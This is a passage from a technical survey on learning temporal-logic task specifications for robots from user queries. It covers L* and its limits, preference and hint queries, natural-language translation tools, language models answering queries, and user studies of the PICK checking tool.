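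### The combination lock

A learner that drops equivalence queries and uses only membership queries cannot learn automata efficiently in general, as an argument about combination locks shows. Suppose the user accepts exactly one ten-step trace, in which the robot delivers at certain steps and does nothing at the others. This trace is like the code of a lock, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. As in the earlier case of a single delivery at an unknown step, each wrong guess eliminates only one possibility, so the learner may have to try 1,023 codes before it knows the right one. For twenty steps the number is 1,048,575.

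Angluin shows that learning a code of n yes-or-no steps can take 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries, although an automaton with n + 2 states recognises it. Angluin (1990) notes in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that the argument holds even if the learner knows a limit on the automaton's size.

A single equivalence query reveals the lock's code, because L* first proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the code. A demonstration would also reveal the code, since the user has to enter it to complete the task. This is one reason learners that start from a demonstration can manage without equivalence queries.

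The reverse case, in which the user accepts every trace except one particular ten-step sequence, remains difficult. Demonstrations of acceptable behaviour will almost never reveal the forbidden sequence, and each answer of "acceptable" rules out only one possibility. A safety rule against a rare sequence of events has this form. A learner can find it quickly only if someone mentions the sequence or if the list of candidates is short.

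Equivalence queries alone are not enough either if the learner must be efficient. With unlimited time, the learner could propose every automaton in turn until the teacher agreed. But Angluin proved in 1990 that no algorithm using only equivalence queries can identify every DFA in polynomial time. L* is efficient because it combines membership and equivalence queries.

### Replacing the equivalence query

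The usual substitute is random testing. The learner draws random traces, asks the teacher to label them and checks whether its hypothesis gives the same labels. The first trace on which they differ serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner treats the hypothesis as correct. Angluin suggested this for cases where the teacher is a human expert.

Random tests can show only that the hypothesis is probably right about most traces of the kind the learner draws. With the twenty-step lock, a thousand random codes would have about a 0.1% chance of including the right one, so the learner would almost certainly conclude that the user rejects everything. Random tests can also miss more ordinary rules. If an alarm goes off in one run out of a thousand, and the rule requires the robot to stop when it does, fifty random runs have a 95% chance of containing no alarm, in which case the robot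 would not learn to stop even though the user answered all fifty questions correctly.

Random testing is also far less practical with a person than with a program. In their worked example, Mascherbauer and Aichernig have the teacher try 500 random words for each equivalence query, although the target has only four states. That is a modest number for a program but far too many for a person. Their proof also shows that, with random tests, L* still finishes and never returns an automaton that is too large. However, it can return one that is too small, as it would if it stopped at C's two states when the user wanted D's three.

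Conformance testing instead chooses the traces systematically, based on an assumption about how many states the hypothesis may be missing. Suppose L* has proposed the right automaton for B, and the learner assumes that the target has at most one more state. The learner then only needs to extend each of the nine traces in the table by every possible step. This gives 28 new questions, which only confirm an automaton that was already correct. If the user had wanted D and L* had proposed C, the same 28 traces would have included {p};{p};{d}. Each additional state the learner allows for multiplies the number of tests by about four, or by 2ᵏ with k propositions.

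*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) describes equivalence queries as often impractical, and sampling and conformance testing as the normal replacements. Its learner needs fewer membership queries because it also asks the user which of two traces they prefer.

### Learning formulas from counterexamples

*Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) keeps the equivalence query but learns a formula instead of an automaton. According to Roy and Huang, a SAT solver finds the smallest LTLf formula that fits the examples, and the learner asks the teacher whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, the learner adds the teacher's counterexample to the examples and runs the solver again.

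The delivery task illustrates how much work this method requires of a teacher. Suppose the target is B, the only example is the demonstration {p};{d}, and size counts nodes as before. The learner might first propose p, "the robot picks something up at the first step". The teacher could object with {}, which is acceptable although it contains no pickup. The learner then proposes ¬d, "there is no delivery at the first step", the smallest formula that fits both traces. If the teacher objects with {d}, the learner next proposes F ¬p, "at some step the robot does not pick anything up", which the trace {p,d} refutes. After three counterexamples, the learner has exhausted the formulas of sizes 1 and 2, but B has size 5.

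A formula is easier to read than an automaton, and the learner never proposes a complicated rule when a simple one fits. But the user has to understand each proposal exactly, which even experienced users of LTL often fail to do. The user also has to supply all the informative traces, whereas Roy and Huang's learner supplies them itself.

*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Linard and Tůmová, 2020) uses both membership and equivalence queries for STL, where traces contain real-valued signals such as a robot's position over time. The learner builds a decision tree that separates acceptable signals from unacceptable ones, and updates it as new labels arrive. It generates its own signals for membership queries. To answer an equivalence query, the method measures a distance between the hypothesis and the target. If they differ, the learner receives a labelled counterexample.

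In case studies inspired by mobile-robot navigation, the hypothesis converged to the behaviour of the system being learned. Roy and Huang point out that Linard and Tůmová show this convergence experimentally but do not prove it. The answers come from a system under test, so the setting resembles the one in which L* has worked well. A person with a rule in mind could not measure how far a formula is from that rule.

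### Teachers who don't know, and environments that answer

L* requires an answer to every membership query, but a person may have no opinion about an impossible or puzzling trace. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023) adapts L* to teachers who can answer "don't know". These answers leave gaps in the table, which a solver helps to fill so that the table still describes an automaton.

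This suits the single-gripper robot. If the user answers "don't know" to the three impossible traces in B's table, there are eight ways to fill the gaps. Each gives a two-state automaton, and all eight agree on everything the robot can do, so the learner can pick any of them. "Don't know" is riskier when the trace is possible and the user cannot decide, because the learner may then fill the gap with a verdict that the user would later regret.

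*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies missing and wrong answers in a related problem. The learner asks which of two objects a user prefers, to work out how the preference for one feature depends on others. The paper restricts the possible networks so that these questions suffice without equivalence queries. For tree-shaped networks, it shows that the learner can handle a limited number of missing or wrong answers, under certain assumptions about which answers are affected.

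In reinforcement learning, the environment can be the teacher. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses L* to learn a kind of reward machine. To answer a membership query, the agent tries to carry out the sequence of events and observes the reward. To test a hypothesis, it trains with the proposed automaton until it receives a reward that the automaton did not predict. The sequence of events that led to this reward becomes the counterexample. No person has to answer questions, but the environment must already give the right reward. The method therefore helps an agent discover the structure of that reward, but cannot find out what a user wants.

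### Which formulas a few traces can identify

The combination lock rules out efficient learning from membership queries for automata in general, but some kinds of formula are much easier to learn. In *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022) look for classes in which a small set of labelled traces fits the target and no other formula in the class except equivalent ones. Without such a set, a small number of membership queries cannot identify the target, because each query only produces one labelled trace.

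Their main positive result is that a learner can use membership queries to identify any formula that describes a single sequence of events, in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the number of propositions. Such a formula states which propositions hold now, which hold at the next step or at some strictly later step, which hold after that, and so on. For example, X F(p ∧ X d) means that the robot picks something up at some later step and delivers at the step after that. Learning these formulas this way avoids the doubling that affects L*.

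The learner begins with a trace in which every proposition holds at every step, and lengthens it until the user accepts it. The length shows how many temporal operators the formula contains. The learner then weakens the trace bit by bit, for example by removing one proposition from one step or inserting a long pause, and keeps each change if the user still accepts the trace. The events that remain at the end are the ones the formula requires. A person might find the early questions bizarre because everything happens at once, but there are relatively few of them.

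A small change to the class is enough to lose this result. Take F(p ∧ d), "now or later, the robot picks up and delivers in the same step", and allow rivals that also use "now or later". One such rival is

F(p ∧ F(d ∧ F(p ∧ F d))),

which can go on alternating between p and d for as long as one likes. Every trace that satisfies F(p ∧ d) satisfies the rival too, because one step with both events can serve all its parts. To accept a trace that F(p ∧ d) rejects, the rival needs a separate step for each alternation. For any finite set of labelled traces, there is a rival with more alternations than the longest trace has steps, and it gives the same verdict on all of them. No finite number of membership queries can therefore identify F(p ∧ d) in this class.

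A limit on the size of the formulas removes the problem. If no rival has size greater than n, Fortin and colleagues need only three traces to identify the rule. The user accepts {p,d} and {};{p,d}, and rejects a trace that repeats {p};{d} n times. The size limit in an enumerated list keeps the computation manageable, and it can also let three answers identify a rule that no number of answers could identify without it.

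Some formulas over four propositions that join just two sequences with "and" need only a finite number of traces, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, settle the question for every fragment of LTL on finite traces that one obtains by choosing which operators to allow. If a fragment contains "until", some of its formulas have no finite identifying set. The same is true of any fragment that has a temporal operator and allows both "and" and "or". Rules B, C and D combine "always" with "if … then", and D also uses "until", so they belong to the kind of language in which labelled traces identify a formula only with some further restriction, such as a size limit.

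ten Cate and colleagues also consider examples that describe a whole pattern of traces. For F(p ∧ d), two patterns are enough, even against every other LTLf formula over p and d. Every trace that contains a step with both events is acceptable, and every trace without such a step is unacceptable. A user who confirms these two statements has identified the rule completely, but has had to judge infinitely many traces at once. That is much closer to answering an equivalence query than to watching a robot and saying whether it did well.

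## Asking for comparisons, hints and demonstrations as well as labels

A user who rejects the trace {p};{p};{d} usually knows the reason, which is that the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first. A yes-or-no label leaves out this reason, so the learner must infer it from further labels. Researchers have therefore asked users for comparisons between traces, hints in words, clarifications of an instruction, or new demonstrations. They have also had a language model answer some of the questions in the user's place.

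### Which of two traces is better

In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah and colleagues (not the team behind the table-setting robot) let the learner ask for either a label or a comparison. In a comparison, the user sees two traces and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that there is no basis for choosing.

To learn about acceptability from such answers, the learner has to assume that the user never prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. Write φ(x) = 1 if formula φ accepts trace x, and 0 if it rejects x. If the user prefers y to x, the target must satisfy

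φ(x) ≤ φ(y),

so the learner deletes every candidate that accepts x and rejects y. If the user calls the two equally good, it deletes every candidate that accepts only one of them. If the user cannot choose, it deletes nothing.

Suppose the candidates are again A, B, C and D, and the learner asks a person to compare {} with {d};{p}, which ends with an undelivered pickup. A rejects the first trace and accepts the second, while B, C and D do the opposite. If the person prefers {}, the learner eliminates A. If the person prefers {d};{p}, it eliminates the other three.

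Comparisons are much weaker at separating B, C and D. A preference is certain to separate two candidates only if each accepts a trace that the other rejects, and in any pair of these, the more permissive rule accepts everything the stricter one does. If C and D remain, the learner might compare {p};{d} with {p};{p};{d}. A user who wants D will probably prefer {p};{d}, but so might a user who wants C and finds that behaviour tidier, so this answer eliminates neither. A single label for {p};{p};{d} would decide between C and D. Demonstrations also cannot rule out overly permissive rules, so comparisons are a poor way to make up for that weakness.

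Comparisons alone cannot identify the target, because a formula that accepts every trace, or none, is compatible with any set of preferences. They work best with labels. If the learner had a complete ranking of 15 traces from best to worst, it would need only four labels to find the point where the traces stop being acceptable.

The assumption can fail in ordinary cases. A user who wants D may well prefer {p};{p};{d} to {}, because a robot that makes one delivery is more useful than a robot that does nothing. But D accepts {} and rejects {p};{p};{d}, so the learner would delete D, which is the target, and keep the other three candidates. The learner should therefore ask which behaviour follows the rule better, though users may still answer a different question.

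### When a comparison is worth its cost

Shah and colleagues give each type of question a fixed cost. In each round, the learner finds a promising label question and a promising comparison, and scores both as

(cost of the question / cost of the dearer type) × fraction of candidates left afterwards,

where lower is better. It estimates the fraction in two ways, from the worst possible answer and from how similar questions have turned out so far, and gradually relies more on whichever estimate has led to better choices. The final choice is partly random, which stops the learner from asking only one type of question.

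Suppose a label costs 4 and a comparison costs 1. A label that halves the candidates scores 0.5, and a comparison that leaves 80% of them scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the learner favours the comparison because its score is lower. But a comparison that eliminates nothing scores 0.25, which is also lower than the label's score. Information gain divided by cost, where higher is better, would give that comparison a score of zero.

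The main experiment uses a robot on a grid. The learner is given the rules that the robot must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and must infer a further rule: after stepping in water, the robot must dry off before it recharges. L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. The mixed learner also needed 2 equivalence queries, and when the penalty for requesting a label was four times that for a comparison, it used fewer than 11 labels but asked more questions in total. Each time the label penalty doubled, the learner requested about two more comparisons for every label it avoided.

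By that measure, the exchange saves time only if a comparison takes less than half as long as a label, which seems unlikely when the user has to watch two behaviours instead of one. Comparisons would then be worthwhile only if people found them easier or answered them more accurately. This experiment cannot show either, because a program gave all the answers, using a randomly generated order of preference that always satisfied the assumption.

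Trading labels for comparisons was also less favourable for some other rules. Shah and colleagues tested the learner on seven small automata that researchers often use as a benchmark. One of them accepts any string with no more than two zeros in a row. When each label counted as eight comparisons, the learner reduced the average number of labels for this rule from 16.6 to 6.8, but asked for 84.3 comparisons. The total was equivalent to 139 comparisons, against 133 for labels alone. By the same calculation, the mixture had a lower total than labels alone for five of the seven automata and a higher total for two.

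*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces all of L*'s membership queries with comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, fills the observation table with symbols instead of observed values and uses the user's preferences to work out how the symbols relate. REMAP has guarantees similar to L*'s but still needs equivalence queries.

### Hints at two levels

A hint is a partial requirement in words. Roy and Huang let their learner ask for hints once per run, at two levels. At Level 1, the user says what type of thing is wrong, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Each type corresponds to a family of formulas, and the families overlap:

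| Type of problem | What the learner asks | Examples from the family |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired behaviour | Does something happen that should not? | G ¬p |
| Missing behaviour | Is something required missing? | F d, G(p → F d) |
| Ordering | Do events happen in the wrong order? | ¬d U p, G(p → X d) |
| Completion | Is a task left unfinished? | F d, F G d |
| Repetition | Does something happen too often or too rarely? | G F d |

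At Level 2, which follows a "yes", the user names the events and says what should happen. If the user says that every pickup must be followed by a delivery, the hint becomes the formula G(p → F d), which is rule B. The hint is correct for a user who wants D, since every trace that D accepts also satisfies B. It does not identify D, but it rejects every trace with an undelivered pickup, whereas a label would reject only one. In Roy and Huang's delivery example, this hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

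The learner can use a hint for ranking or for pruning. With ranking, it keeps every candidate but starts its comparisons with those that need the fewest changes to fit a hinted family. With pruning, it searches the formulas that fit the hint first, and widens the search only if none of them agrees with the labels. For a Level 2 hint, a formula fits if it rejects every short trace that the hint rejects.

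Roy and Huang tested both on their 36 benchmark targets, with a program supplying the hints. Pruning with correct Level 1 hints reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 (10%) on free traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 (16%) in environments. The learner also had to generate about a fifth fewer formulas. On the targets for which a Level 2 hint existed, pruning reduced the number of labels by just under two. Using both levels together reduced it hardly any further.

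These savings are small, since the user also has to answer the hint questions. However, the Level 1 averages understate the value of a hint, because only 10 of the 20 free targets belonged to one of the families. If the other ten gained nothing, a hint saved about three labels for each target in a family. A hint is worth asking for if giving it takes the user less effort than two or three labels, which is plausible when the user has just rejected a trace and knows why.

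Ranking barely changed the number of labels. It mainly helped the version of the learner that compares its hypothesis with a shortlist of three rivals. In environments, ranking raised that version's successes from 40 to 64 out of 80, because it shortlisted rivals that the learner could distinguish from the hypothesis.

### Why a wrong hint can hide the target

When the learner used hints for ranking and compared every rival, it identified the target in every run even if the hints were wrong, and the number of labels changed by at most 3%. Wrong hints did much more damage when the learner used them for pruning. With wrong Level 1 hints, it identified the target in 74% of runs on free traces and 54% of runs in environments. With wrong Level 2 hints, it identified the target in 58% of runs on free traces.

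Pruning fails because the smaller search may still contain a formula that fits all the labels, so nothing prompts the learner to widen it. Suppose the user wants B but says that each delivery must come at a later step than the pickup, which is rule C. The learner then considers only formulas that reject {p,d}, so it never asks about that trace, whose label would expose the mistake. A simple safeguard would be to show the user one or two traces that the hint forbids before relying on it.

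Roy and Huang give a subtler example. The target is G F a, which on any trace with at least one step means that a holds at the last step. The hint is F a, "a happens at some point", which follows from the target on every trace except the empty one. G F a accepts the empty trace because there is no step at which it could fail, while F a rejects it because a never happens. The learner therefore looked only for formulas that reject the empty trace, and returned F G a, which differs from the target only on that trace.

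This error would not matter for a robot. Roy and Huang deliberately chose wrong Level 2 hints that contradict the target on as few short traces as possible, so some of the other failures may also be minor. A real user's mistakes could be larger. The experiment also assumes that each Level 2 hint is translated correctly into a formula, which language models often fail to do. Until that translation is reliable, ranking with these hints is safer than pruning with them. Level 1 hints need no translation, but the results in environments show that pruning with them is also risky.

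### Asking about the instruction itself

If the user has given an instruction in words, the learner can ask about the unclear parts. DialogueSTL, the system described in *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022), does this. It takes a sentence and one or two demonstrations, matches phrases in the sentence with propositions and operators, and lists STL formulas with blanks for details such as times and objects. It can then ask the user four types of question: whether tasks have to happen in a certain order, which object or place a phrase refers to, how much time is allowed, and how the user would reword a phrase it could not match.

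For "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", the system generates nine formulas. It asks whether the two tasks have to happen in that order, and a "yes" eliminates six of them. The three that remain are:

- lamp on ∧ cube held: both are already true at the start.
- lamp on ∧ F(cube held): the lamp is on at the start, and the robot holds the cube at some point.
- F(lamp on ∧ F(cube held)): the lamp is on at some point, and from then on the robot holds the cube sooner or later.

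The demonstration begins with the lamp off, so only the last formula fits. The user then fills in the blanks, for example with 15 seconds for the lamp and a further 10 for the cube. A learner could need ten labels on traces of different lengths to find a limit of up to 1,000 whole seconds, while a user who knows the limit can state it in one answer.

*Systematic Translation from Natural Language Robot Task Descriptions to STL* (Mohammadinejad, Paul and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the method. Tested on 142 paraphrases of simple commands, this version found the correct formula 72% of the time, usually after one to three questions. A program that had access to the correct formula answered the questions. DeepSTL, which translates a sentence directly without questions or demonstrations, found the correct formula 20% of the time.

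The system failed on every conditional command, such as "If fire is on, turn off the fire, else pick up the key". The correct formula needs the operator G, but the command contains no word like "always", so the system never included G in its candidates. None of its questions could reveal the omission. Mohammadinejad and colleagues began the work before today's language models were available, and note that these models seem to translate well. A better translator would make such omissions rarer, but a user would still have to supply times and objects that the command leaves out.

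*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) asks the user to check the translation piece by piece. A language model translates the whole sentence and shows which part of the formula it derived from which phrase. The user can correct, add or delete these pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again. For the test sentence "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the model produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The writer meant that b must hold at the same step or the next, and correcting the translation of one phrase to b ∨ X b fixed the formula.

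Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a model to find hard. Codex, a language model from 2022, translated 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. The researchers then corrected the phrases, raising the total to 31 with an average of 1.4 rounds per sentence. They knew which formula each writer had intended, so the result shows that local corrections can repair a translation, but not that users would notice what needs correcting.

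The method suits engineers who can read short formulas, but anyone else would do better with a distinguishing trace. In the example above, the learner could show {a};{};{b}, where b comes two steps after a. The model's formula accepts this trace and the writer's formula rejects it, so a single label would reveal the misunderstanding.

### Choosing where the person demonstrates

Extra demonstrations often teach the learner little because people tend to repeat themselves. In *Efficient Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Human Demonstrations using Experiment Design*, Sobti, Shome and Kavraki (2023) get more varied demonstrations by changing the setting each time. Their learner uses the same three kinds of clause as the table-setting robot, but applies them to places to visit or avoid.

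Suppose every demonstration so far has visited red before blue. This may be a rule, or red may simply have been nearer. The learner chooses the next setting as follows:

1. It estimates which places the user is avoiding and which are goals.
2. It picks an order of the goals that contradicts the orders it currently believes in most, such as blue before red.
3. It draws an efficient path to the last goal and places the other goals along it in the chosen order.

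The easiest route now reaches blue before red. If the user takes it, red does not have to come first, but a detour to reach red first suggests a rule that it must. The planning step also saves a lot of computation, because even a small screen with six coloured regions allows about 53 billion arrangements.

Sobti and colleagues tested this with 20 students with little experience of robotics or temporal logic. Each student steered a simulated robot around a screen with four goals and two obstacles, and gave ten demonstrations under each of three conditions: a fixed setting, random settings, and settings chosen by the learner. Five students did each of the four tasks, giving 600 demonstrations in total.

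When the task required all four goals to be completed in a set order, every condition worked well because there was only one correct order to show. When any order was allowed, students in the fixed setting gave very similar demonstrations, and the learner wrongly inferred that the order mattered. Random settings did better, and chosen settings did best. The same was true when the task required only part of the order. With chosen settings, the learner came close to the correct formula within ten demonstrations in every task, even though some students broke the rules by mistake.

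This is one of the few results in the area that comes from people and includes a comparison with simpler methods. It suggests asking for a demonstration when the learner's current rule seems too strict, because a single acceptable counterexample can disprove a false restriction. A label can do the same with less work for the user, for example when the table-setting robot places a bowl on a bare table and the user labels this acceptable. But the user then has to watch the robot do something that may be wrong, while a demonstration keeps the user in control. Rearranging the setting is easy on a screen but much more laborious in a kitchen. The method also relies on people taking short routes, but the learner does not make full use of that assumption, because it treats a deliberate detour like any other demonstration when it updates its beliefs.

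### Letting a language model answer

The learner can get answers to some questions without asking the user. If the instruction says that every pickup must be followed by a delivery, anyone who reads it can reject the trace {p}, which has a pickup but no delivery. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) uses a language model to answer such membership queries from a task description. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and after an "unsure" the learner moves on to another trace.

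Their experiment uses the same lava-and-water task. In one condition, the description leaves out the rule about drying off, as if the user had forgotten to mention it. Two demonstrations hint at the missing rule. In one, the robot slips into the water and then detours to a drying tile before it recharges. A second program looks for labels that would explain such choices. The detour makes sense if going straight from water to recharging is unacceptable, so the program adds a trace of that direct route as a negative example and the learner searches again.

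With the demonstrations alone, the learner reached its limit before finding an automaton that scored as well as the correct one. The score combined the automaton's simplicity with how well it explained the demonstrations. When the learner could also question the language model, many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found one that was almost indistinguishable from it in that environment. The description alone was not enough either, since the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations even when the description contained all the rules.

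Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it could not tell, then answered anyway. These guesses added unrequested conditions to the automaton. They did more damage when L* chose the questions, because many of its questions concern traces that make little difference to the rule. A learner that asked only about disagreements between small automata did at least as well as L* throughout, and gave the model fewer chances to make mistakes.

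These tests used Mixtral-8x7B, which is now far out of date. It sometimes answered after checking only one of the rules, and current models would make fewer such mistakes. But even a better model would lack information that the user never gave. Suppose two users both type "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", but one wants C and the other wants D. A model that sees only this sentence has no basis for giving them different answers about {p};{p};{d}, so any definite answer would be wrong for at least one of them.

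Common sense can fill some gaps, since most people want a robot to stay out of lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword" because it misleads the learner when a rule is unusual. An engineer testing a waterproof charger might want the robot to recharge while wet, and a model that rejects this as unsafe would eliminate the correct rule. The model should therefore answer only what the instruction settles, and the learner should pass every "unsure" on to the user. In the delivery task, the model could reject {p} without asking the user, while {p,d} and {p};{p};{d} would still go to the user.

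## What the questions demand of people and how well people answer

In most of the experiments so far, a program that knew the target formula answered the questions without error. People misread traces, and sometimes a question makes them realise that they had not decided what they wanted. The most detailed evidence on how they cope comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool called PICK. The user describes a rule in English and then judges concrete examples until only one formal version of the rule is left. The team tested PICK with crowdworkers on LTL, regular expressions (patterns that match strings of text) and access-control policies (rules for who may do what with a resource).

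### How PICK turns judgements into votes

PICK begins with several candidates, by default about four. They can come from different language models, from one model asked repeatedly, or from deliberate changes to a formula. The most useful changes imitate mistakes that people make. When Greenman and colleagues had people write LTL formulas, the most common mistake was leaving out an "always". For rule B, G(p → F d), that gives p → F d, which checks only the first step and so accepts {d};{p}. Another mistake is thinking that φ U ψ can hold even if ψ never happens. Half of the students in one round of the study and nine of eleven in another read formulas this way. Read this way, rule D would accept {p};{}, in which the robot never delivers.

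The user sees two traces at a time and marks each one as acceptable, unacceptable or unsure. PICK converts these answers into votes:

- "Acceptable" is a vote for every candidate that accepts the trace and a vote against every candidate that rejects it.
- "Unacceptable" is a vote against every candidate that accepts the trace. Candidates that reject it gain nothing, so none of them can win just because the user disliked everything else.
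- "Unsure" changes no votes.

PICK removes a candidate after two votes against it. The last remaining candidate wins once it has enough votes in its favour, normally one, though the studies required four. In early pilots, one vote against removed a candidate, and many participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two votes reduced the share who did so by 27% on average.

Some pairs of rules cannot produce two votes because they differ on only one trace. If a panel has only a red light, for example, "red is on exactly once" and "red is on at most once" differ only on the trace in which red never comes on. The current version of PICK lowers the threshold in such cases.

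Earlier answers stay on the screen, and the user can change them. A changed answer can bring back a removed candidate, because PICK keeps counting votes for every candidate. If no candidate is left, the user can reword the description, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

Requiring votes in favour also means that PICK keeps asking when one candidate is left, which can sometimes reveal that the target is missing from the list. Distinguishing traces alone cannot do this. Suppose the user wants D, but the list contains only A, B and C. The user rejects {p,d} and {p};{p};{d}, which gives A and B two votes against and C one. C is now alone but has no votes in its favour, so PICK shows more traces that C accepts. If one of them is {p};{};{p};{d}, with two pickups and one delivery, the user rejects it, and the empty list shows that something is wrong. This depends on luck,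 since PICK may collect its votes for C without showing such a trace.

### Fifty novices and a panel of lights

For the LTL study, the team recruited 50 crowdworkers who had some programming experience and knew basic Boolean logic ("and", "or", "not"). They did not need to know LTL and never saw a formula. After a tutorial and a few practice traces, each participant worked through three English rules about a panel of coloured lights. Each trace was a series of pictures of the panel at successive moments, with an arrow pointing back to show which part repeats forever.

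The candidates were correct and incorrect formulas that people trained in LTL had written for the same rules in two earlier studies, *Little Tricky Logic* and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues). The people who wrote the formulas also served as the comparison group.

PICK users ended with the correct formula in 56.0% of cases, while the trained people had written a correct one in 43.3% of cases in the first study and 44.0% in the second. The team published the results for each task only as a chart, so the percentages for single tasks below are calculated from the odds ratios and totals in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages (Artifact)* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026).

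| Rule | Candidates | Novices with PICK | Trained writers, first study | Trained writers, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 68% | 25% | 25% |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for good | 7 | 38% | 27% | 34% |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 62% | 78% | 72% |
| All three | – | 56.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% |

The PICK users' advantage over the trained writers comes entirely from the "exactly one state" rule. On the other two rules together, PICK users were right 50% of the time and the trained writers 52% and 53%. PICK users did worse on the red-and-blue rule, although that difference could be due to chance.

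"Exactly one state" suits PICK because trained people tend to get it wrong in the same way. They write F(r ∧ X G ¬r), where r means that red is on. This formula requires red to be on at some point and off forever from the next state, but it also allows red to flash on and off several times first. Twelve of the 57 students in one round of the first study made this mistake, as did two researchers in formal methods. A person who knows no logic can still reject a panel on which red comes on twice.

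The comparison does not show that novices with PICK understand temporal rules better than trained people. The trained people had to write a formula from scratch, whereas PICK users had to recognise acceptable behaviour, and the correct formula was always on their list. Recognition is easier than writing for trained people too. In their later study, Greenman and colleagues found that students who had learned LTLf misjudged whether a formula accepted a trace 2–3% of the time, but wrote 21–25% of formulas incorrectly. Among researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics, the figures were 8% and 34%. A fairer test would give the same people the same list of formulas with and without the traces.

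### Choosing from a list without examples

The studies of the other two languages come closer to that test. A control group of 50 people read the description and chose from the list of candidates, with the option of answering that none was correct. Two other groups of 50 used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one with them hidden.

| Task | Control | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
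|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both PICK groups did better than the control group on every task. The differences were statistically significant for both groups on the a-and-b strings, the dates and the accounting documents, but for only one of the two groups on the times and the gradebook. Experienced people also made mistakes when they chose from the list. Of the 13 control participants who used regular expressions regularly, none got both the a-and-b strings and the dates right.

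The result for dates probably overstates slightly how well people answered, because the right outcome there was to eliminate every candidate, and careless answers tend to do that too. In the policy study, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate everything, although the correct policy was on the list. Prasad and colleagues point out that this is still a safer mistake than the control group's. A user with no policy left knows there is more work to do, while a user who has chosen a slightly wrong policy may not find out for some time.

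Checking a formula without examples is hard even when people put in more effort. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, showed 55 adults STL rules for a player in a game like capture the flag and asked whether every movement that a rule allowed would win. Participants were right 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw example paths before answering. They took 36 and 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the control group, but their accuracy of 66% and 67% was not significantly better than the control group's 62%. Of the paths drawn without a software check, 34% broke the rule they were meant to illustrate. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find the edge cases and show them to people, as a learner does when it constructs a distinguishing trace.

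### Where eight to sixteen judgements go

PICK users who found the correct LTL formula needed a median of 8 judgements for the rule with 3 candidates, 16 for the one with 7, and 14 for the one with 9. If every answer were correct and each question split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, nine candidates would take at most four questions, since log₂ 9 is about 3.2.

In the red-and-blue example, the target is G(r → F b), where r means that red is on and b means that blue is on. One rival, r → F b, checks only the first state. The other is equivalent to G(X r → F b), which allows blue to come one state before red. Both rivals accept every trace that the target accepts, so a correct answer of "acceptable" can never count against them. Both also accept a trace in which blue is on first, then red, then nothing, but the target rejects it. A learner that trusted every answer could therefore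 finish after asking about this one trace.

PICK needs two such rejections because it removes a candidate only after two votes against it. It also needs four accepted traces to give the target its four votes. That makes at least six judgements, and the median is eight, which leaves at most two that contributed nothing. About half of the judgements therefore go towards confirming the winner, and many of the rest ensure that a single mistake cannot remove a candidate.

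When there are more candidates, the choice of traces adds further questions. Prasad and colleagues' procedure looks for a trace on which two candidates disagree, without checking how evenly it splits the others, so an answer may count against only one candidate. The effort depends more on how the rules overlap than on how many candidates there are, since seven candidates took more judgements than nine.

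The same procedure would be a lot of work for the delivery task. Suppose all four candidates are included, the user wants D, and the opening pair is again {p,d} and {p};{p};{d}. Rejecting both removes A and B and leaves one vote against C. When one remaining candidate is stricter than the other, PICK can show a trace that both accept next to one that only the looser candidate accepts, such as {p};{d} and {p};{};{p};{d}. The user accepts one trace and rejects the other, which removes C and gives D its first vote. With PICK's normal setting, the user finishes after four judgements, twice the minimum. With the setting used in the studies, D still needs three more votes, and each comes paired with a trace that D rejects, so the total can reach ten judgements.

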